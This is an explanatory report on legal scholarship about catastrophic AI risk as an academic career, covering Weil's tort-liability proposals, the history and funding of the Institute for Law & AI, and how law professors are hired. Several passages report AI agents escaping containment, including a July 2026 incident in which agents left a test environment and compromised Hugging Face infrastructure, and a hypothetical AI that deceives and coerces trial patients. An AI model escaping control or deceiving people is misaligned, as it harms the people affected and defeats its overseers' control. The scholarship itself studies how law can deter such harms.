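# Academic Legal Scholarship on Catastrophic AI Risk as a Career

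## What these scholars do and how law schools employ them

Academic legal scholarship on catastrophic AI risk is research, mostly by law professors, on how legal rules could lower the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale. These scholars write about who should pay when an AI system does damage, what a government may require of the companies that build such systems, and whether developers can build AI agents that obey the law. Some of them call the field AI safety law. The field is small, and most of the posts are at American law schools, which also expect these scholars to teach.

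### Catastrophic risk and frontier AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or permanent loss of human control. Existential risk covers only the catastrophes that end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold, which lawyers eventually need. California set one in September 2025 when it enacted Senate Bill 53, which Wharton's *SB 53* describes as the first US statute to focus squarely on AI safety.

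The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. Lawful federal government activity does not count.

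Scholars often have much larger harms in mind than the statutory definition requires. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor at Touro University Law Center, said in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*) that he is concerned with harm so large that nobody could collect compensation for it, such as a million deaths or human extinction. He estimated that current insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, ten times California's property threshold. A disaster could therefore meet the statutory definition and still be small enough for victims to be compensated through an ordinary lawsuit, so it helps to check which threshold an author is using.

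Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The California Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The legislature seems to have known that a fixed threshold would fit poorly as the frontier advances, since the Act requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

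This scholarship differs from other legal work on AI mainly in the size of the harm it addresses. Other legal scholars might ask whether a hiring program discriminates against older applicants, whether a company may train a model on novels without permission, or whether an attorney may file a brief that a chatbot drafted. These are serious questions, but the answers do not depend on whether AI could kill thousands of people.

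A scholar's field of law is a poor guide to whether their work concerns catastrophic AI risk. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) list research questions in tax, antitrust, criminal, corporate and intellectual property law, among others. They ask whether an agreement among AI companies to pause development would break antitrust law, and whether the government would owe compensation under the Constitution if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Their intellectual property questions concern trade secrets and incentives for safety research, not who owns a chatbot's output. The boundary isn't sharp, though. The eight scholars define safety concerns as the potential for large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and freedom", but their list also includes the environmental cost of training AI systems and the fair distribution of the gains from AI,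 which many people study without considering catastrophe.

Most of the work concerns liability, law-following AI, or public regulation. Scholars who write about liability ask when an AI company should pay for the harm its systems cause, and how much, so that the prospect of paying makes the company careful. Those who write about law-following AI propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of human laws even when told to break them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lays out the wider programme of legal alignment, which includes this proposal. Those who write about public regulation study what legislatures and agencies should require of frontier developers, and how far constitutional limits allow it.

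### What a law article does

These scholars mainly write law articles. In a law article, the author typically finds a gap in legal doctrine (the rules that courts apply), proposes a rule to fill it, and defends the rule against objections other lawyers will raise. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the subject of the AXRP interview, is a good example.

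Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, from car accidents to defective products. It makes people pay for the harm they cause, and in theory the expectation of paying makes them take the right amount of care. The gap Weil identifies is that this incentive fails for the largest harms. If an AI system kills a million people, the award will bankrupt the company and most of it will go unpaid; if the system kills everyone, nobody is left to sue. The company therefore has too little financial reason to worry about the outcomes that matter most. Punitive damages, which are money on top of the victim's loss, could in principle correct this, but under current law a court must find malice or recklessness before awarding them.

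Weil's rule would make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that suggests it could have gone far worse, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the disaster the company risked. His example is a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or 100 expected deaths. At the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use, that is $1 billion, which courts would spread over the smaller cases that victims can bring.

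Weil also responds to the objection that no jury can estimate the probability of human extinction. Weil argues that a jury would only have to decide what risk the developer should have seen when it trained and deployed the system in question, and that rough answers are good enough as long as juries do not systematically err in one direction. The argument depends heavily on that last condition, because random errors leave the expected payment about right but a shared mistake about the size of the risk does not. Weil acknowledges that specialists disagree deeply about how likely these catastrophes are.

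Scholars also take up questions that earlier articles leave open. Weil describes his ideal regime as independent of any one country's law, but the legal tools in his paper are American, and he invites scholars elsewhere to work out their own. He also pointed to an unsettled problem in negligence, the branch of tort law concerned with carelessness. A defendant pays only for harm of a foreseeable type, and a misaligned AI system will probably do damage in a way nobody predicted in detail. In April 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, published a research article on that problem, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Other articles are more useful to people who draft statutes than to people who argue cases. In September 2024, for example, LawAI published one solely on how to define "frontier model" in law.

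### From article to law

In the interview, Weil explained how an article might change the law. He has the most control over the academic route, in which he persuades other legal scholars, some of them write articles that agree, and a litigant who wants a judge to adopt the rule can then cite that scholarship. Practising lawyers can also argue directly for strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of carelessness) before any case with catastrophic implications arises, and ask for the enlarged punitive damages as soon as one does. Meanwhile, scholars and advocates can approach state legislators or, in California, put a question to the voters.

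Whether a reform should go through courts or legislatures depends on the reform. Weil was mildly optimistic that courts would extend strict liability to AI on their own, because they already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. He thought his punitive damages rule was too big a step for judges and expected it to need legislation. Courts have no power to create a duty to buy liability insurance. He also did not expect them to rewrite state wrongful death statutes, which in almost every state give no damages for the value of the victim's life to the victim. The most distinctive part of his proposal therefore depends on legislatures, which by his own account almost never pass reforms that make suing easier.

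He answers that if the public one day wants strong action on AI, legislators may be weighing bans or moratoria, and a rule that companies pay for the harm they cause will look moderate by comparison. He wants the rule worked out by then. This is a reasonable case for writing early, although an article could sit unused for years, and its author couldn't tell whether it had failed or might still be used.

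*The Relationship between StudZR and U.S. Law Reviews* (Hlavaty, 2025) reports a study that put the overall citation rate of law review scholarship in Supreme Court opinions at 34.0 percent for the 2013 through 2023 terms. This is weak support for Weil's first channel, because a judge can cite an article without being influenced by it, and the tort rules he wants to change vary by state and are largely up to state courts.

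Scholars' work with legislators is easier to observe. Gabriel Weil regularly consults with legislators and other policymakers, according to his board member profile from the Center for AI Policy, *Gabriel Weil*. On August 24, 2026, LawAI (2026) co-hosted an event on a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of containment, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia gave the keynote. In one of those incidents, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant for incidents much like this one, which did limited damage but could plausibly have led to something worse.

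Weil argues from law and economics, the school of thought that judges legal rules by the incentives they create. He observed that many progressive scholars distrust it because of the politics of the people who fund much of it, and he saw room for colleagues from other traditions to argue for the same reforms on different grounds.

### The job and the ladder

Columbia Law School's *Do I want to be a law professor?* describes a job made up of research, teaching and service, with a usual load of three to four courses, including some basic courses that the school needs someone to cover. Weil, for instance, teaches tort law. Service includes committee work, legislative work and amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court), so much of Weil's list of channels already falls within what a law school expects of its faculty.

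Law professors' jobs center on teaching more than an aspiring researcher might expect. In a fall 2023 survey of 1,890 law faculty, 69 percent ranked teaching as their most important responsibility and 21 percent ranked scholarship first, according to the Association of American Law Schools' *Highlights from the American Law School Faculty Study* (2024). Sixty percent spent a quarter of their time or less on scholarship. These figures include clinical and legal writing teachers. Among tenure-track classroom faculty, 33 percent put scholarship first, and Columbia Law School notes that most schools, especially prestigious ones, treat research achievement as crucial.

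In the United States, the path begins with the J.D., a three-year law degree taken after a bachelor's degree. Few law schools hire people straight out of the J.D. *After SLS*, Stanford Law School's guide for its graduates, lists the usual next steps as a clerkship of one or two years with a judge, two or three years of legal practice, a fellowship at a law school, or some combination. The fellowship is a temporary post that gives candidates time to write the articles hiring committees now want. Candidates then take a tenure-track post, a probationary job as an assistant or associate professor, and are later reviewed for tenure, which makes the appointment permanent. AALS found that 62 percent of tenured faculty earned tenure within five to seven years of starting to teach. Someone who clerks for one year, spends two years as a fellow and earns tenure after six years on the tenure track would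 be tenured 12 years after entering law school.

Most scholars in this field entered law teaching by the same routes as other law professors. Peter Salib, now at the University of Houston, was a Climenko Fellow at Harvard, according to Harvard Law School's listing for a talk he gave there, *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025). The biographies that Arbel and colleagues attach to their agenda show other routes. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah clerked for two Supreme Court justices and then practised at a large firm. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham clerked for a federal judge, worked at a telecommunications firm and co-founded a software company. Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota came from the Justice Department's National Security Division. Weil came from climate policy, including work for the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Arbel and colleagues insist that a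 background in mathematics or engineering is unnecessary, and these careers support that claim, though Noam Kolt, another of the eight, holds a joint appointment in law and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

### Outside the United States

Hiring criteria for legal academics differ between countries. Zimmermann (2020), in *Akademische Karrierewege für Juristen im Vergleich*, recalls that in the early 1990s an American candidate could win a tenure-track post on grades, clerkships and a reputation for brilliance, with almost no publications. Fellowships are now becoming the norm, and American schools increasingly look for a Ph.D., typically in a field such as economics, history or philosophy. German candidates still write a *Habilitation*, a second major thesis of hundreds of pages. France has the *agrégation*, a competition in which candidates get 24 hours to prepare a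 lecture on an unfamiliar topic. In Scotland the doctorate is an established enough requirement that *Career Paths into Legal Academia in Scotland* (Sweeney, 2020) devotes a section to it.

Zimmermann also notes that leading American law schools prize work that looks at law from outside, through economics or philosophy, whereas German scholars regard the systematic analysis of doctrine as central to the discipline. The American schools are probably more receptive to an article that borrows its argument from the economics of risk.

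Students edit most American law reviews, while most European law journals are peer-reviewed, as *Tiny Heart Beating* (2009) observed. *Why and How to Become a Law Professor* (2023), a Canadian guide, puts the average American article at just under 25,000 words including footnotes, and the average article in Commonwealth journals, which established professors usually edit, at just under 10,000 words excluding footnotes. An article written for one market often needs heavy cutting or expansion for the other.

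The American and British systems overlap. On a University of Reading research page, a law academic says probation targets in Britain consist of a set number of peer-reviewed articles or their equivalent, plus grant applications up to a certain total. American law review articles could count as equivalents, even without peer review. According to another University of Reading page, British law schools also expect new lecturers to teach the foundations of the subject and rarely let anyone teach only a specialism.

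## How the field grew from 2020 to 2026

The field grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, a charity launched in 2020 to study how law could protect future generations, and an August 2023 meeting in San Francisco, where law professors from several fields discussed AI safety. The charity later narrowed its work to AI and became LawAI. Many people now belong to both the LawAI and San Francisco groups, so it is easy to overestimate the field's size by counting them twice.

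### The Legal Priorities Project

The Legal Priorities Project announced its launch in August 2020 and traced the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Christoph Winter, who then taught law at ITAM in Mexico, led the project and founded it with Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. By the launch, they had raised two rounds of funding from one donor, Ben Delo.

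In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter said legal scholars should rank possible research questions before choosing among them, ideally from first principles and evidence. His own group, the Legal Priorities Project, ranked the protection of future generations first. Its research agenda, published in January 2021, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, had four main subjects: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. It listed space governance and animal law as candidates for later.

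The staff then tried several ways of using the law. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, followed them for *Existential Advocacy* (2024). He reports that they spent the first year on the agenda and on building a network of students and young lawyers, and the second on policy advice focused on AI. After that, they formed a litigation team, hiring a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer. The team soon moved toward advising on proposed legislation and regulation. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project said it would ideally hire a senior researcher with a background in US law to work on advanced AI.

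The organisation eventually dropped everything except AI and changed its name. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the staff had looked at problems ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design before deciding that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that few people were doing rigorous legal research on it.

### Bliss's study of the lawyers

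Bliss's article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* is the first empirical study of lawyers who work on existential risk. It combines an ethnography of the Legal Priorities Project with 53 semi-structured interviews and a systematic review of online material. The interviewees worked full-time for 18 organisations. Most of the project's work was remote, so Bliss observed it largely by video call. Only about a dozen people attended its all-hands meetings.

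Bliss calls these lawyers' approach the "priorities methodology" and traces it to effective altruism. They start from a basic moral aim, such as raising human well-being or reducing suffering, and then pick a cause based on how important, neglected and tractable it is. They compare strategies by expected value, weighting the size of each effect by its probability. None of the advocates he met claimed that the world was very likely to end soon. They thought that even a modest chance of so large a loss justified the work.

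This method largely explains why the organisation narrowed to AI. Bliss cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Ord concedes that these estimates are highly speculative, but anyone who ranks causes this way will find it hard to justify having a small staff work on space law.

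Most public interest lawyers don't work this way. Bliss cites earlier research by Deborah Rhode, who found that only 14 percent of public interest law organisations used extensive formal processes to make decisions.

Bliss also describes four norms in the group's culture, which he calls uncertainty, deliberative rationality, supportive dissent and epistemic identity. Members admitted what they didn't know, distrusted strong emotion as a guide, and disagreed with one another warmly. Lawyers learn to argue one side with confidence, and members acknowledged that the norms conflict with parts of a lawyer's professional identity. Even so, Bliss found that they kept to the norms remarkably well.

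The main tension he finds is over growth. In other causes, public opinion and grassroots support have made legal activism more effective and more accountable. But research on social movements suggests that building such support takes emotional appeals, almost the opposite of the advocates' culture of open doubt. The advocates worried that a broad campaign would weaken their method and make existential risk a partisan issue. Staying small also had a drawback, because most people affected by their choices had no say in them.

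Future generations can't instruct or dismiss the lawyers who act for them, so a small group has to decide what those generations would want. Critics of the wider movement say it draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Legislators raised a more practical version of this complaint. One interviewee recalled them asking how they could think about existential risk with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat".

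Winter gave Bliss access to the organisation, Bliss calls the public criticism of the movement shallow and inaccurate, and LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as a research affiliate. This gives little reason to doubt his account of how the group made decisions, but it does make him a sympathetic judge of whether those decisions were good. His interviewees came from organisations concerned with existential risk, so the study provides little evidence about contracts or criminal law professors who took up AI safety after 2022 and never joined the movement.

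### The 2023 meeting and the professors' network

The August 2023 meeting brought in more of these professors. More than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The legal scholars' fields included constitutional law, cybersecurity, contracts and administrative law. Arbel and colleagues report that the group agreed that AI would affect the whole of society and could cause large-scale harm, but disagreed about how much and how soon it would change things.

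The participants also agreed that lawyers had distinctive expertise to offer. AI researchers worry about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Arbel and colleagues see it as a version of the principal-agent problem, which arises whenever someone relies on another person with different interests. Lawyers have long dealt with that problem when working on the duties of employees, trustees and company directors.

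The research agenda *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* came out of this meeting. Eight of the scholars published it on the legal website Lawfare in March 2024: Yonathan Arbel, Ryan Copus, Kevin Frazier, Noam Kolt, Alan Rozenshtein, Peter Salib, Chinmayi Sharma and Matthew Tokson. Ten of its 64 questions are general, such as whether regulators should focus on research and development or on particular uses of AI. The other 54 come under eleven headings, nearly all of them fields of law. Constitutional and administrative law has nine questions and environmental law has two. The eight scholars warned that the list reflected the views of a small group at a single meeting.

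This arrangement is easier for newcomers to take up than the Legal Priorities Project's agenda was. In 2021 the project started from causes and considered what law could do about each, so readers first had to accept an argument about which causes mattered. An antitrust professor who opens the Lawfare agenda finds three antitrust questions and can start on one without changing fields or taking a view on future generations. The agenda also doesn't mention effective altruism. That probably made it more appealing to scholars who had to satisfy colleagues and student editors.

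By March 2024 the scholars also had an organisation, the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), a network of law professors. The agenda called it "newly formed" and said it would offer a community for exchanging ideas and a place to present draft papers to colleagues for criticism. Silicon Flatirons lists Yonathan Arbel as a co-director of CLAIR. The network held a writers' retreat in February 2026.

The group's early plans also included a symposium, an event and set of articles that a law review devotes to one subject. In *Funding a Consortium of Legal Scholars and Academics doing AI Safety*, an undated request probably from around the end of 2023, Salib asked donors to cover flights and hotels. He thought a symposium at a top law review would give the subject prestige and make later efforts easier. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, backed the request and wrote that interest in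 AI safety was already "quite high within legal academia". His main doubt was whether the law reviews would agree. The request raised nothing because Manifund, the funding platform, had already spent its pool for the year.

Arbel leads a programme at the University of Alabama School of Law for research and teaching on AI and law, with a particular focus on AI safety. The programme's page, *AI Legal Studies*, lists no other staff. It features four articles by Arbel; one proposes a framework for regulating AI systems, and the other three are about contracts and legal interpretation. A professor in this field may well spend more than half their time on ordinary legal questions about AI, and the programme seems designed to allow for that.

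### How large the field is

LawAI is the easiest part of the field to measure because American charities must report their finances to the tax authorities. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* reproduces the figures from LawAI's filings, which still use the organization's original name.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 |
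| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 |

Growth was uneven. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the project had received nearly $1.2 million by July 2022 from the Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. If all of it arrived in 2022, it made up about four-fifths of that year's revenue. FTX collapsed that November. The project wanted at least $1.1 million to operate for another year, but it took in less than that in 2023 and ended the year with net assets equal to about ten weeks of spending.

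Revenue then rose eightfold in 2024. Almost $5 million of that year's giving came from the National Philanthropic Trust, according to Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which compiles grants from funders' tax filings. The Trust manages charitable accounts for donors, so the record doesn't show whose money it was.

For 2025, LawAI reports expenses of $5.1 million, about two and a half times the 2024 total, and growth in its core team from 20 to 28 people, including operations and communications staff. Its 2024 tax filing lists pay of $121,000 for one research fellow and $192,500 for Winter as president.

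LawAI received 6,089 applications to its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before. The 2025 total includes a new winter programme, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the 2024 total. This is good evidence that law students and young professionals want paid work on AI. It is much weaker evidence of how many want to become law professors, since applicants may have had a government or company job in mind.

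Attendance figures have a similar problem. LawAI counts more than 200 participants across its three main events of 2025, but they included students and practitioners as well as academics, and some people may have attended more than one event. The most scholarly of the three, a workshop on law-following AI, drew more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related disciplines, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

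Professors are the hardest group to count because nobody has published a census. The team pages of LawAI's annual report are a reasonable place to start. They list ten law professors, including Gabriel Weil and Winter, who is now at Cambridge, and three fellows at the law schools of Chicago, Pennsylvania and Texas. Six of the eight scholars in the 2023 group behind the Lawfare agenda are already among these thirteen. Adding the other two, Copus and Tokson, brings the total to twelve professors and three fellows.

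That number is a minimum, since some professors in the field surely have no tie to either group. It could also overstate how much work is being done, because an affiliation may take up very little of a professor's time. Still, someone entering the field now can expect to know most of the established scholars by name within a year or so.

### Why it grew when it did

The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain how the field started, because OpenAI released it in November 2022, when the Legal Priorities Project was more than two years old and already giving policy advice on AI. General academic interest in AI and law was also growing by then. Matthew Sag's annual *Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* began in early 2022, and its past participants include Salib and Frazier. Arbel published an article on contracts and AI reading tools that year.

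The timing of the field's later growth is consistent with ChatGPT having drawn scholars to it. The San Francisco meeting took place nine months after ChatGPT's release. Bliss notes that over roughly a year, forecasters on one prediction site moved their average date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) from 2057 to 2031. Law professors who had considered catastrophic AI risk a problem for the next generation now had reason to think it might arrive before they retired. This evidence is only about timing, though, and nobody seems to have surveyed these scholars about why they took up the subject.

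Philanthropic money explains the think tank's growth much better than it explains the professors' organising. LawAI could hardly have grown to 28 staff without the 2024 gifts, and its spending rose right after they arrived. The professors organised while money was short. They first met in the year the Legal Priorities Project's revenue fell by a third, and they published their agenda even though the symposium request had failed. Their universities already paid their salaries, and donors helped indirectly, since a nonprofit hosted the meeting.

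Donor money may matter more for the next group of professors. In 2026 LawAI advertised its first academic fellowship, for people who plan to apply for law teaching jobs in the United States, according to HeySuccess' *Law & AI Academic Fellowship*. If the fellowship works, donors will have begun to affect who gets hired to teach law as well as who works at a think tank.

Demand from legislators mostly came later, although in December 2022 Congress passed an act requiring federal agencies to assess existential risk. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, two months after the scholars met, and the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. By June 2025 LawAI's staff were briefing congressional aides on a proposal to block state AI laws, and Winter served as a legal adviser to the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

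Judging by the tax filings, legislators and regulators have paid for little of the growth. LawAI's income from services, which would include any consulting fees, was zero until 2023 and made up 1.9 percent of revenue in 2024. Legislators and regulators have more clearly influenced what the lawyers work on. The Legal Priorities Project hired litigators and soon had them advising on bills, and LawAI now drafts model legislation. Regulators have also started hiring from the field. Two of LawAI's former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more accepted offers to start in 2026.

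## Writing on liability for frontier AI

The United States has few laws written for frontier AI, so most disputes over the harm it causes fall under general tort law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the country's default way of governing the technology. Scholars in this field mostly ask whether tort law could cope with a catastrophe, and what courts or legislatures would have to change if it couldn't. Weil wants large changes, while Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants smaller ones and doubts that any version of tort law will be enough.

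### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. That usually means naming a precaution the defendant should have taken. Weil told AXRP that victims of an AI system will struggle to do this, because nobody yet knows how to build reliably safe systems. He also thinks courts ask too narrow a question. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to reject the argument that a company should never have built the system.

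Products liability offers victims of AI harms limited help. A company is liable for a manufacturing defect (an item not made as designed) however careful it was, but an AI system is more likely to have a design defect. For a design defect, the victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is almost as hard as proving negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Products liability also would not cover a model that a company only used internally.

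Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a blasting crew whose rubble hits you. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats their activities as abnormally dangerous. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

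Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added on top, and scholars disagree about their purpose. Some think they express society's disapproval, which would justify current law in reserving them for malicious or reckless defendants. Others think they should make defendants pay for harm that compensatory damages miss. If only one victim in ten sues, a company pays for a tenth of the harm it causes unless each award is ten times the loss. Polinsky and Shavell, of Stanford and Harvard, argued for this second view decades ago, but courts didn't adopt it. Weil builds on their work and considers them much more prestigious than he is, so he takes the courts' response as a warning about his own chances.

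### Harms too large to pay for

Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 million. The expected loss to the rest of the world is $80 billion, counting 8 billion lives at $10 million each. The company therefore has a strong financial incentive to take a bet that is bad for everyone else.

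Ordinary damages can't correct this, because the victims of a large enough disaster couldn't collect them. The $10 billion insurance ceiling that Weil cites would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Letting victims sue several companies for the same harm doesn't help much. Weil estimates, in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the article, that it would raise the largest collectable sum by less than a factor of ten.

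### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

Under Weil's strict liability rule, courts would treat it as abnormally dangerous to train or deploy an AI system that nobody can reliably predict or control. A victim could then recover damages without identifying what the company did wrong. If several companies contributed to the same system, for example by training, adapting or selling it, each would be strictly liable if its own step was abnormally dangerous, and liable only for negligence otherwise. Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt the rule until somebody persuades them that the risk is real.

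The insurance requirement would grow with a system's dangerous capabilities. A company would need coverage based on expected capabilities before training a system, and on measured capabilities before deploying it. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and set the required coverage accordingly. The company could go ahead if it found an insurer willing to write a policy it could afford. Executives who don't believe in the risk would therefore need the agreement of a more cautious decision maker, the insurer.

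Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone far worse, to deter companies from taking risks too large to insure. Weil would allow part of the money to go to an AI safety fund instead of the victims, since the deterrent works as long as the company pays.

He sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum:

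S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, judged at the time it trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's own loss and CT is all the harm from the system that courts can compensate, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of the compensable harm.

EP and EA adjust that share for how closely an injury is related to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when a company takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms.

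Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that patients lose $20 million and the system's ordinary billing mistakes cost some clinics $30 million. Deception is closely related to how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, so EP is 0.8 for the patients and 0.3 for the clinics. The average, weighted by the size of the losses, is 0.5.

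| | Injured patient | Overbilled clinic |
|---|---|---|
| N, uncollectable expected harm | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CP, this plaintiff's loss | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| CT, all compensable harm | $50 million | $50 million |
| EP, link between this injury and the uninsurable risk | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| EA, average link | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S, punitive award | $16 million | $6 million |

The two plaintiffs lost the same amount, but the patient gets more because preventing her injury would have done more to prevent a disaster. If every victim sues, the patients collect $640 million and the clinics $360 million, for a total of $1 billion, which equals N.

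The company's total punitive damages therefore fall only as much as the catastrophic risk does. With an EP of 0.3, precautions that halved the billing mistakes would cut N by 15 percent, to $850 million. A fix that had no effect on N would lower the ordinary damages the company owes, but the remaining plaintiffs would share the same $1 billion in punitive damages. The exception is a company that prevents every compensable injury. It pays nothing, however large N is, because nobody can sue.

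The awards can also become too large to collect. In the post, Weil considers a system with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. Counting only people now alive, N would be $80 billion, or eight times the insurance ceiling he cites. A few of the largest technology companies might be able to pay that, but a smaller developer would go bankrupt. Weil told AXRP that the award would be too big if the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent, but by his own figures, many companies would be unable to pay at far lower odds.

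### Objections to the punitive damages

The most obvious difficulty is estimating N. Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause an uninsurable catastrophe and testing for each. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing it, and another the chance that a capable system would do so. Multiplying the two chances by the size of the harm, then adding the results for every item on the list, gives a minimum for N, since the list will leave some possibilities out. Experts for each side would then argue about the figure in front of a jury.

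The estimate has to reflect what the company knew, or should have known, when it acted. Weil is a little inconsistent about what this means. In the post, he says that evaluators shouldn't raise their estimates because an injury later occurred. In the interview, he says that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known, as long as nobody infers too much from it. A jury would probably struggle to maintain this distinction.

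In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2024) replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. He also points out that regulators need to know more than juries would, because they have to decide what companies should do about the danger as well as how large it is. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers regulation because the risk is uncertain, but his formula needs a more precise estimate than most regulation does. People who disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of catastrophe might still agree to require a safety test, but under the formula they would disagree by the same factor about how much the company owes.

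One way to narrow the jury's task is to set a formula for punitive damages in advance. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, with damages rising by a set formula as an incident matches more items. Weil finds that formula arbitrary. He also thinks many of the items are matters of degree, so juries would still have plenty of discretion. He would welcome a better formula with inputs that are easier to estimate, and notes that a legislature could require juries to follow it.

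The proposal also depends on smaller disasters coming first. If a system behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, courts never get a case in which to award the damages. Weil answers that companies only need to expect such cases, so in principle the rule could work without anyone ever paying. But he agreed with a reader that it would work poorly if the people running AI companies expected few such cases. He also worries that companies would get rid of the warning cases without reducing the underlying danger, so he wants the formula to weight EP heavily.

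The evidence on this is better now than when he wrote, because the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was a near miss of this kind. But it doesn't show that a near miss would come before every kind of catastrophe, and a system that can hide its intentions seems the least likely to produce one.

The proposal has legal obstacles too. Courts have no precedent for awarding punitive damages based on harm that never occurred, and Weil sees no way for them to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for AI alone. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how large punitive damages can be relative to the victim's loss. In the hypothetical case above, the patient's award is 32 times her loss, and a higher N would raise the ratio further.

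Weil thinks the Supreme Court is unlikely to accept his rule if state courts develop it on their own. A statute would help because part of the constitutional concern is whether companies had fair notice, and a statute would warn them in advance. It would not solve the problem of the ratio, which could be harder.

### Whether insurers can price the risk

Weil trusts insurers because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that they might not know better than the developers what to look for. An insurer that can't price a policy will probably refuse to write it or charge a great deal. Weil would accept that result for a dangerous system, since he wants companies to wait if they can't show that deployment is safe enough. But if no insurer would write a policy, an insurance requirement would amount to a ban, which legislators who voted for it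 as a moderate alternative might not expect.

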